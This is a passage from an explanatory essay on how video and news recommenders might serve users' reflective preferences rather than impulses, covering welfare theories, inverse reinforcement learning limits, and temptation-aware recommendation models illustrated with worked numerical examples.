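To get more guidance, Bernheim and Rangel would discard suspect choices, meaning those made when the person misunderstood what was on offer. For example, when American visitors to Britain look left, step into the road and are hit by a car coming from the right, nobody concludes that they preferred to be hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from psychology or neuroscience, from a simple test of what the person knew, or from the person saying afterwards that he had overlooked something. If autoplay started the dog video before Karim had seen the menu, the app should ignore that view. Tiredness makes a choice suspect only if it stopped him from taking in his options.

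If Karim understood his options both times, the disagreement between his Sunday and Monday choices remains. Some would trust Sunday's choice because he made it away from temptation. Others would trust Monday's, on the grounds that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone can't settle this. The app can't settle it by asking Karim which choice should count, because his answer would be another choice made from a distance. Deferring to that answer would need a further justification, and so on without end. Appealing to his second-order desires leads to the same regress.

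Another possible rule is to follow whatever the person does most often, which is roughly what a recommender does when it learns from viewing records. Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways to count and that a person may decide best in a rare situation. Karim opens the app at nine on most nights and plans his week only once, but he may still decide better when he plans.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

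Economists who want to correct people's choices often ask what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it assumes a rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell, and that removing the person's biases would reveal what that agent wants.

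Removing a bias does not always reveal a preference. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues illustrate the point with a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. Suppose these facts don't determine which is better overall. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. In that case, even a Joe who made no mistakes would have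 no fixed preference between cake and fruit for the cafeteria to discover. Similarly, Karim might watch whatever was at the top of the screen even if all his errors were corrected.

The argument also counts against calling System 2 the true self, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their model of long sessions. Infante and colleagues point out that, on the usual account, System 1 is evolutionarily older and activates System 2 to help with difficult problems. There is no particular reason why a system with that role should have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

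Fumagalli replies that informed preferences don't require an inner agent. A preference need only rest on accurate information and fit with the person's other preferences, both of which are matters of degree. When these criteria don't give a single answer, they may still give a range, such as the least and the most that someone would pay for a mug. *On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) also questions the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for such preferences.

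Both sides are right about different cases. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making a mistake, and telling Karim how long a documentary lasts doesn't require believing in an inner agent. Their argument challenges the assumption that a correct answer always remains once the errors are removed. A recommender that uses a single hidden score for "what Karim truly prefers" relies on that assumption.

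Sugden would give up the search and judge economic arrangements by a different standard, which Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes as a contractarian replacement for the utilitarian basis of economics. In Hausman's summary of the dispute, Infante and colleagues want policy to make it easier for people to choose, rather than to satisfy purified preferences. An app built this way would make both the documentary and the dogs easy for Karim to find, without ranking one as better for him.

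### The pleasure counts too

The dog videos satisfy one of Karim's preferences, and they also make him laugh at the end of a long day. On a mental state theory, his welfare depends on how he feels, and an impulsive pleasure counts as much as an equally strong planned one. A recommender built on such a theory would ask people how they felt during and after watching, and rank videos by the predicted answers. The theory helps correct models that give no value to System 1's enjoyment.

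Harsanyi's main objection is that people want more than pleasant states of mind. They want real friends and real achievements, not just the belief that they have them, and parents make sacrifices for their children's happiness rather than their own. Suppose a documentary full of invented facts leaves Karim feeling just as entertained and well informed as an accurate one. A system that ranked by feelings would rank them equally, even though Karim would be annoyed to learn that the facts in the first were invented.

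Feelings are also hard to measure. Infante and colleagues note that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. If an app asked Karim about his life just after he watched a film on ancient Rome, he might give extra weight to how much he was learning.

Harsanyi still allows that pleasure can matter. People have informed preferences about their own pleasures, so a preference theory can give Karim's enjoyment the weight he would give it on reflection. That weight can determine which recommender is better. In the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the recommender for actual preferences scored higher on enjoyment, and the one for ideal preferences scored higher on leaving readers better off. If we treat the two scales as comparable and take a weighted average, the recommender for actual preferences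 does better once enjoyment gets more than about 59% of the weight, and sensible readers could disagree about whether it should get that much.

### Why he wants documentaries

A ranking that puts documentaries above dogs doesn't include Karim's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix people's values with impulses, addictions, passing fads and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether they do so out of ambition or because other people expect it.

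They add that every attempt to clean up preferences relies on outside judgments, such as what counts as full information or which conditions are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel concede that analysts may disagree about the ancillary conditions. Fumagalli also accepts the point, but doesn't think it is a special weakness of preference theories, since nobody can assess welfare without some view of what is worth having.

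Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which represent what people care about, their reasons, and how their values are linked. For example, an assistant might find that a user who asks about health is hoping for vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Suppose Karim's app learned that he wants documentaries because his daughter is studying history and he wants to talk to her about it. A ten-minute film on this term's topic would then serve him better than a prize-winning one about squid. The app might also learn that he watches dog videos because he needs rest, which is also something he values. It would then have to fit two good things into one evening, which is much easier than resolving a conflict between two kinds of video.

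Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also needs a way to decide what counts as a value. They want to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and community, from mere tastes and addictions, and they say this imposes no single idea of the good life. But a majority can still misjudge an individual. For example, if Karim and his brother keep in touch by sending each other dog videos every night, a model could easily classify the habit as a taste.

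*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the criticism to alignment research generally. It rejects the assumptions that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that aligning a system with one person means matching that person's preferences. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role instead. A librarian will lend Karim a thriller without comment, won't pretend that a dull book is gripping, and may remember that he once asked about Rome. To do this well, she needs a shared understanding of what librarians are for, but no theory of his welfare. Video apps have no such settled role, so someone would have to work one out.

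### Who gets to call it a mistake?

Suppose the product team decides that documentaries are better for Karim and makes the dog videos hard to find. He could fairly complain of paternalism, meaning that the team is overriding his choice for his own good. Infante and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate does it for the child's welfare, though the child is right that chocolate is a pleasure. Someone who describes an adult's choice as an error can present the same interference as helping him get what he wanted all along. Karim's choice is more like the child's than like taking the wrong medicine, because he does enjoy the dog videos.

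The best-known reply comes from Sunstein and Thaler, who invented the cafeteria example. Some food has to go at the front of the counter, and if the position affects what people take, the manager can't simply give them what they would have chosen anyway. Sunstein and Thaler infer that a well-meaning manager should arrange the food to make customers better off. An app also has to put some video first, so it will influence Karim. But the product team could let him decide what comes first, so the example doesn't show that the influence should reflect the team's opinion of how he spends his evenings. Stray and colleagues observe that even letting users vote on the ranking would leave the company with some responsibility, because someone has to choose what they vote on.

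Bernheim and Rangel reserve paternalism for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as young children or adults with severe dementia. A tired warehouse worker is far from that category. For people who do belong to it, Bernheim and Rangel would look to the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound.

For everyone else, it matters how the app tries to change a choice. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman and Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves a person in control of his decision, from using flaws in his decision-making to steer him. A line beside the documentary showing its length and Karim's rating of the last one gives him a reason to watch it. Moving the dog videos to the third screen, where he is too tired to look, exploits the same weakness that supposedly made his choice unreliable. If he reads the line and still picks the dog videos, he may be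 giving in to temptation or making good use of half an hour, and he can judge which better than the product team can.

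## Can a system tell a user's values from their biases?

If the product team at Karim's video app decided to serve what he would want on reflection, it would still have to work out what that is, mostly from records of what he watched. What people watch depends on what they value and how they decide. A viewing record contains only the combined result, so different mixtures of values and biases can explain it equally well.

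In the click model by Agan and colleagues, the value u that a user gets from a post from outside her group and the strength b of her bias affect her clicks only through u × (1 − b). If Nina clicks on 62% of such posts, u × (1 − b) must be 0.5. The posts could be worth 1 to her with a bias of 0.5, or 0.5 with no bias. More clicks would make the 62% more precise but would not separate u from b. The app could estimate u from her clicks on posts by her own group, where b has no effect, but only by assuming that she values both groups' posts equally.

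### Four explanations of one viewer

AI researchers call the attempt to infer what someone values from what they do inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is never enough. They describe a person in three parts:

- The reward function R gives a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person values each action in each situation.
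- The planner p is the rule that turns those values into actions, including all the person's biases.
- The policy π is what the person does in every situation.

A planner p and a reward function R explain the person's behaviour, or policy π, if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more data can't help.

Dana uses an app that offers her another clip whenever one ends, and she always watches it. All four explanations in the table predict this equally well.

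| How Dana decides | What she values | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she values most | Watching 1, stopping 0 | More clips |
| Does what she values least | Watching −1, stopping 0 | No clips |
| Watches whatever her values are | Watching 0, stopping 0 | Makes no difference |
| Gives in to the clip in front of her | First five clips 1, later ones −1, stopping 0 | Five clips |

Any reward function fits Dana's behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always watches the next clip, so her behaviour rules out no reward function. Whatever a system does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half as bad as the worst possible loss.

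### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The explanation that Dana does what she values least is far-fetched. Scientists usually avoid such explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the principle fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function.

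Any explanation that fits Dana also describes her behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. It therefore cannot be much shorter than a bare description of what she does. The explanations in the first three rows of the table are hardly any longer than that. A programmer could take the description of her behaviour and add an instruction to ignore her values, or give a score of 1 to whatever she does and call her perfectly rational. The same methods work for anybody, including a smoker who keeps trying to quit, and calling everyone perfectly rational is the extreme form of revealed preference.

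A sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify when each bias operates and how strongly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would contain many such facts, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

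This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Simplicity has another weakness that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take any sensible explanation and reverse both the person's values and the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by about two minus signs. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore doesn't settle whether Dana wants to stop after five clips or wants to stop before then and carry on afterwards.

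People nonetheless judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Dana's own opinion of how rational she is would be useful evidence, but such opinions vary between cultures and can change with the order in which questions are asked.

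Other evidence can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob bets confidently and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her values in the two cases are opposites. We could tell them apart by learning how she reasoned or by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But a choice made with full knowledge reveals her goal only if we assume that she is trying to achieve it.

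A recommender's designers must likewise either add an assumption or add another kind of data, which also requires an assumption about how it relates to users' values. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), for example, proposes comparing users' ratings with their choices.

### Assuming the bias is known

Psychologists have studied some biases closely enough to write formulas for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses hyperbolic discounting, a formula for present bias that divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. A person with k = 1 prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the formula discounts the $110 to $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23.

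Suppose a dog video is worth 6 to Karim while he watches it, and a documentary is worth 2 while he watches it and another 7 the next day. On Monday evening, with k = 1, he values the dog video at 6 and the documentary at 2 + 7/2 = 5.5, so he watches the dog video. On Sunday, he values watching the dog video on Monday at 6/2 = 3 and the documentary at 2/2 + 7/3 = 3.3, so he queues the documentary. A system has to treat one of these choices as random error unless its model includes discounting. With the formula, it can explain both choices and will infer that the documentary is worth more to him in total, by 9 to 6.

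Evans and colleagues applied this idea to simple maps of someone walking to a place to eat. Their program compares many possible people, who differ in values, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and gives more weight to those likely to take the observed route. On one map, a walker heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whether the walker preferred the café or the doughnuts, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the start. It makes sense if the walker set out for the café without foreseeing the temptation. On another map, the walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation might.

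In one test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a version without discounting favoured the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which is too close to half to show that people generally reach that conclusion. In another test, 120 people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of such walks, but they had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café. People without such evidence suggested mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

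These tests compare the program with onlookers judging an imaginary walker, so they can't show that the method finds what a real person values. The formula also builds in an answer to the dispute about Karim's welfare, because adding up his rewards without discounting favors his Sunday preferences. The same choices could also occur if Karim didn't discount at all but failed to imagine on Sunday how tired he would be on Monday.

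Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks and starts it a month early, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night.

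### Learning the bias where the goal is known

If a system knows what someone is trying to do in some tasks, it could learn their biases from those tasks and correct for them in others. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people moving around mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They trained a neural network on the rewards and a person's moves in 7,000 mazes, so that it learned how that person turned goals into actions. They then kept the network fixed and, for 1,000 other mazes, searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's moves.

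They also tried a version with no known goals. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted both the network and the estimated rewards to fit the person's moves. This version relies on people being close to rational.

The twelve simulated people included some who were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also acted partly at random. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the method's reward estimates. The last two columns are for one of the twelve, a hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee temptation.

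| What the method assumes | Reward recovered, all twelve | Reward recovered, discounter | Discounter's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% | 86% | 60% |
| The person is rational but noisy | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Biases match those in mazes with known goals | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| The person is close to rational | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Only that biases are the same in every maze | 3% | 3% | 71% |

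The method with the weakest assumption predicted the discounter's moves best but recovered almost nothing of what the discounter valued. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this problem. Recommender companies usually test a model by how well it predicts behaviour, so a company could improve that score for years without learning anything about what its users value.

Learning the biases introduced error, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. An exact planner that assumed perfect rationality recovered 96% of the reward from the discounter, more than either learning method, even though its assumption was false. But it recovered only 9% from a rational person who acted partly at random. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will probably need to combine psychologists' knowledge of biases with learning from data.

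If a system has an accurate model of a user's bias, the bias can help it infer what the user values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person reveals hers by taking the risk and heading for the reward she prefers.

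A video app can sometimes infer what a user is trying to do. If Karim searches for how to fix a dripping tap, his goal is fairly clear, and the app could measure how often other videos distract him from it. But he may be much harder to distract when there is water on his kitchen floor than when he is relaxing on the sofa in the evening. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and they tested the method only on simulated people.

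### Trusting one button

A platform can also pick one rare action whose meaning it trusts and use it to interpret the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for Twitter's notifications, using data from millions of users. They chose clicks on the "See less often" button as the trusted action, which they called an anchor.

Let V be 1 if a user values a notification and 0 if she doesn't, and let A be 1 if she taps the button. Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody taps it on a notification they value, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. More generally, the method requires that

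P(V = 1 | A = 1, S, C, O) = P(V = 1 | A = 1)

where S, C and O record whether she saw the notification in the app's notifications tab, clicked on it there, or opened it from her phone's home screen. Once she has tapped the button, in other words, knowing what she did beforehand tells us nothing more about whether she valued the notification. The reasoning is that people give such strong feedback only when they are sure. The method also requires the button to respond to value whatever else the user did, and tapping it must not affect her other recorded actions.

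The researchers also had to estimate how often people click on notifications they value. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

Suppose people click on 10% of random notifications and 20% of chosen ones. Unvalued notifications then have a click rate of 10%. If half of the chosen notifications are valued, those must have a click rate of 30% for the average to be 20%, so three quarters of the clicks on chosen notifications are on valued ones. Of 1,000 clicked notifications, 250 are therefore unvalued. If users tap "See less often" on 25 of the 1,000, each tap represents ten unvalued notifications. Now suppose that users replied to 100 of the 1,000 and tapped the button on one of those. This implies that about ten of the 100 were unvalued, so a clicked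 notification that gets a reply has a 90% probability of being valued.

On the Twitter data, the estimated probability of value was 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 93% after a reply and 95% after lingering for more than 12 seconds. The method also detected differences that fixed weights would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from her home screen (91%), but not if she was already in the app when she clicked on it (64%).

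The method can fail when users reply in anger. Some may reply to a notification they wish they had never seen, then not tap "See less often" because they want to keep arguing. The method would count their replies as signs of value. A button like this is also better at detecting what annoys people than what tempts them. Karim, for example, is unlikely to tap it on the dog videos, even on evenings when he later regrets watching them.

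The results also depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about which actions affect others. An earlier version of the model ignored that people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and are then more likely to tap the button. In that version, a click lowered the estimated probability of value from 50% to 32%, and watching a video lowered it to 25%. Milli and colleagues noticed the mistake because they expected both actions to be signs of value. That expectation was probably right for notifications, but checking the estimates against the researchers' expectations can't reveal that the expectations are wrong. The researchers suggest also comparing the estimates with surveys and watching for users who complain or leave.

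### Waiting to see who comes back

Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed learning from return visits, model the rate at which someone opens an app as

visit rate = μ + the sum over past sessions of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

where μ is a base rate and s is the time since the session. The first term in the brackets is the pull of impulse, and the second is the effect of usefulness. Each α is the average number of extra visits that a session leads to directly, and depends on how well its content matches the user's impulses or her needs. Each β determines how fast the effect fades, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster.

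Suppose one session is purely moreish and another purely useful, and each leads to 0.25 extra visits on average. Let β₁ be 4 and β₂ be 1, with time measured in days.

| Days since the session | Extra visits per day, moreish | Extra visits per day, useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

A company that counted visits would rate the two sessions equally, but it could tell them apart by when the visits happen. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions vary in content, and what the app shows doesn't depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. A recommender that learns from each visit breaks the last condition.

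When the researchers gave both effects the same speed in simulations, the method made very large errors in separating the user's impulses from her needs. Habit could cause this problem on a real platform, since it lets impulsive use affect visits for weeks. The method also assumes that the slower effect is the useful one, which the data can't show. A clear tutorial that solves a user's problem in one visit may give her no reason to return. The researchers generated their synthetic data from their own model, so their tests show only that the method works if the model is right. They expect the method to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right, because other studies have found that people tend to stay longer with services that are useful to them.

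The method also needs a lot of data. In the simulations that varied the speeds, the researchers used about a million sessions for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. A rough estimate would need fewer sessions, but most people will never produce enough data for a precise one.

### Pooling people who differ

Because each person produces so little data, companies have to combine data from many people. Milli and colleagues fitted one model to all users. Agarwal and colleagues suggest merging people who behave alike into a "super user" and then refining the estimates for each person.

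Statisticians often use a compromise called partial pooling, which starts each person at the group's average and moves towards her own record as it grows:

estimate = (n × own rate + m × group rate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of observations of her, and m determines how much weight the group gets. Suppose 30% of a group's sessions run longer than people intended, and m is 20. If a new user has had five sessions and none ran over, the estimate for her is 24%. After 180 such sessions, it is 3%.

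Partial pooling needs a record of which sessions ran longer than the user intended, and viewing data alone don't contain one. Viewing data from more people only describe behaviour more precisely. To separate values from biases, the company has to assume either that people share values or that they share biases, and the choice can change the answer completely.

Luis watches 6 videos per session and Beth watches 9. For both, a video they want is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1. Suppose the company uses the session model by Kleinberg and colleagues and knows that Luis's appetite for more videos (q) is 0.8 and his chance of continuing on impulse (p) is 0.5.

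| What the company assumes | Beth's wanted videos | Beth's unwanted videos | Beth's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the same self-control as Luis (p = 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| She has the same appetite as Luis (q = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Two assumptions fit Beth's nine videos exactly. One is that she and Luis have equal self-control, in which case she gets more from the app than he does (his benefit is 4) and the company should learn from her enthusiasm. The other is that they have equal appetite, in which case she gets much less than he does and could use some help leaving.

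Sorting people into groups by behaviour doesn't avoid this problem. Someone who watches nine videos because she wants them would end up in the same group as Beth, who wants only five. To tell them apart, the company could ask some of its users how long they had meant to stay. It would then have to assume that users who didn't answer resemble those who did. That assumption may be wrong, because people with little self-control may be more or less willing than others to answer.

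### Can language models supply the missing assumptions?

If people understand one another through shared assumptions, a language model trained on their writing may have learned some of those assumptions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that two options can differ in thousands of ways, so a huge number of preferences could explain a choice between them. It reports that language models reliably gave reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in words. This ability would help a system set aside the idea that Dana does what she values least. It would help less in determining whether she enjoys her tenth clip, since either answer is reasonable.

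Several projects now use language models to infer why people behave as they do. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) infers people's beliefs from their web browsing as a step towards recommending content. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) tries to find each user's own motivations, on the grounds that a goal chosen by designers won't suit everyone.

Models make many mistakes when inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on demonstrations of how someone likes things done, such as going to the sink before using a knife. The model correctly named about 63% of preferences between options and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. Newer models may do better. But these preferences were visible in what the person did, whereas a recommender would also have to recognise when someone's behaviour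 goes against their values.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses that problem directly, but its subjects are language models playing strategic games. The researchers estimated each player's preferences and decision errors together. This predicted new behaviour better than assuming the players planned perfectly, and the estimates from one game were of some use in others. That is encouraging, but in Shah and colleagues' mazes, the method that predicted best had learned almost nothing about values.

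A more direct test with people is whether they recognise themselves in the result. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model rated participants on 19 basic values from their casual conversations with it. Participants then compared a chart of these ratings with a chart of their own survey answers, without knowing which was which. About 75% thought the survey chart represented them better, and 25% preferred the model's. Some of the model's errors concerned subjects that had never come up. One man had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6 in the survey, but the model gave it 2, apparently because he hadn't mentioned it. A recommender could easily make the same mistake, since Karim can't click on anything the app has never shown him.

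## What should be recommended to people who differ in self-control?

Suppose a video app could tell its users' values from their biases, so that it knew what Karim, Beth and Luis each get from a video and how easily each of them gives in to a tempting one. It would still have to decide what to recommend, and the most valuable video isn't always the right choice. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as a first rental from Netflix's postal DVD service, and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

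### Enrichment, temptation and the alternative

In the model by Anwar and colleagues, each item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment, u, is what she gets from consuming it, and its temptation, v, is its immediate pull on her. She chooses by a mixture of the two:

choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

The weight c lies between 0 and 1 and measures her self-control. She compares the recommended items with one outside option, which has a u and a v of its own, and takes whichever scores highest. The recommender's aim is to maximise the enrichment of whatever she ends up doing, on the app or off it. (The session model by Kleinberg and colleagues concerns how long people stay, whereas this one concerns what they pick.)

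Suppose Beth and Luis get the same enrichment from everything and feel the same temptation, but c is 0.25 for Beth and 0.75 for Luis. These numbers are invented.

| Option | u | v | Beth's score | Luis's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Outside option: gambling online | 0 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
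| Outside option: studying | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

When the alternative is gambling, Beth chooses it over the documentary because gambling scores 3.75 with her and the documentary scores 3.5. If the app offers popular science instead of the documentary, she watches it and gets a payoff of 5. But if the app also shows the cat video, she picks that and gets a payoff of 1. Luis would choose the documentary from any list that contains it, so the app should show it to him.

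Beth's case shows that recommending one more item can hurt a user, contrary to the common assumption that the user can just ignore it. In Anwar and colleagues' model, a single extra item can do any amount of harm if it is tempting enough and poor enough. Learning what people like can therefore harm them too, because recommenders usually learn by showing a varied selection, which may well include something the user can't resist.

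The best single video to show when the alternative is gambling depends on the user's self-control, c. It is the documentary if c is above about 0.27, popular science if c is between 0.17 and 0.27, and the cat video if c is below 0.17, because that user would choose gambling over the other two. Beth is just below the 0.27 threshold, so a small error in estimating c could change what the app shows her. If the app wrongly thinks she would watch the documentary, she gambles and loses the 5 she would have got from popular science. If it wrongly thinks she wouldn't, she watches popular science and loses only 3. The app should therefore show her the documentary only if it is at least 62.5% confident that she would watch it.

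When Beth's alternative is studying, the app should show her none of these videos. She would stop studying to watch any of them, and even the documentary would leave her worse off by 1. Luis would study whatever the app showed him, so he loses nothing if it shows no videos. Anwar and colleagues add that a sufficiently dull suggestion may work as well as none. In their example, a student who is shown an informational video about large language models goes back to preparing for her exam.

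### Choosing one round at a time

The app usually won't know what Beth would otherwise be doing. Suppose she is equally likely to gamble or to study.

| What the app shows Beth | Enrichment if she would gamble | Enrichment if she would study | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Documentary | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Popular science | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Popular science has the highest average. If the chance of gambling fell below 44%, showing nothing would be better. The documentary does badly because it works only on the evenings when Beth doesn't need something to watch.

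Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender that knows all the values and probabilities need not plan ahead, for example by saving a good film for later. It can follow a greedy rule, which recommends in each round the item with the highest average of this kind among those the user hasn't yet consumed.

The user always picks the highest-scoring item in a list, so for the proof a list is equivalent to that item alone. Suppose a plan starts with a lower-ranked item and follows the greedy rule from then on. If the greedy rule would have shown that item later anyway, showing it first only changes the order and gains nothing. Otherwise, it replaces an item with a higher average. The greedy order is therefore at least as good in both cases. The rule is right for a single round, and this argument extends it to two rounds, then three, and so on.

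Changing the order is harmless only if each outside option has the same probability in every round. Suppose the app knows that Beth's alternative is a dull television programme (0, 1) tonight and the casino tomorrow, and it has a historical drama (8, 6) and a lecture (7, 0) to recommend. The greedy rule shows the drama tonight. Tomorrow Beth chooses the casino over the lecture, so the total is 8. Showing the lecture tonight and the drama tomorrow would give 15. People's alternatives do vary predictably from one evening to the next, so a real recommender would have to plan more than the theorem implies.

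### Learning the two values from ratings and choices

To estimate u and v separately, Anwar and colleagues combine what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They treat a rating as another mixture of enrichment and temptation, with weight f on enrichment, and assume f is larger than c because rating something takes more thought than choosing it.

Suppose f is 0.75 for Beth. The cat video then has a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. If the app had both scores and both weights, it would solve two equations for the two unknowns and get the correct values, u = 1 and v = 9. If it treated her rating as pure enrichment, it would get u = 3. In practice, the app records which item she chose but not the choice score, so the method searches for the values that best reproduce everyone's ratings and choices together. It describes each user and item with a few numbers,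 which lets it use other people's data to fill gaps in hers.

Ratings that depend more on enrichment than choices do are a reasonable assumption for films, though someone may also rate a documentary highly because it seems respectable. The assumptions about outside options are more troublesome. The app can see that Beth took none of its suggestions, but it can't see what she did instead. Anwar and colleagues assume that the scores of outside options follow a bell curve, which the method fits to the data, and propose brief surveys to find their average enrichment, u₀. They then estimate the value of recommending an item as

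P × u + (1 − P) × u₀

where P is the probability that the user chooses it. This formula is valid only if outside options that are hard to resist are on average as enriching as those that are easy to resist, and for Beth they are not. On her uncertain evening, the documentary has P = 0.5 and u₀ is 4.5, so the formula values it at 6.25 when its true value is 4. The app would show her the documentary instead of popular science, and she would be worse off than with an empty page. People with little self-control are the ones most likely to have a tempting and worthless alternative, so the method could easily fail those it is meant to help. A survey that asked what people do on the evenings when they leave, and not just how good their evenings are on average, would be a start.

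### Tests without users

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. Most users had a c near 0.25 and an f near 0.75. After 25 rounds of random suggestions, each user had 50 rounds with 15 items chosen either by the new method or by a recommender that ranked by enrichment alone, temptation alone, predicted ratings or predicted clicks.

It gave users the most enrichment in every case, whether it knew all the values or had to estimate them. Among the other methods, ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment when the platform's items were better for people than the alternatives but less tempting, because it kept people away from something worse. When the alternatives were more enriching, every standard method did harm by drawing people away from them. Even ranking by enrichment did this, since the best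 video on the platform could still be worse than what the user would have done otherwise.

The simulated users chose and rated by the rules the method assumes, so the theorem more or less guarantees its success with full knowledge. Its success with estimated values is better evidence, because the estimation could have failed. But in the simulations, enriching things had only a weak tendency to be less tempting, so they hardly test cases like Beth's.

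The researchers' second test drew on 32 million ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site. The records don't include what the site recommended or what people passed over, so the researchers generated this data. They sampled some users and films, treated each rating as a choice, and used a standard recommender to produce the list the person might have seen at the time. They counted any rated film outside the sample as an outside option. They also assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment, estimated everything else, and simulated 50 rounds, treating the estimates as the truth. The new method again did better than ranking by ratings or clicks.

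No users chose from the lists in this test. The "outside options" were other films, which are a poor proxy for sleep, study or gambling, and people may have rated films long after seeing them. The test shows that the method can run on real ratings, but it is unknown whether the method would leave anyone better off. Researchers could find out by running an experiment on a live service and asking people about their evenings as well as their viewing.

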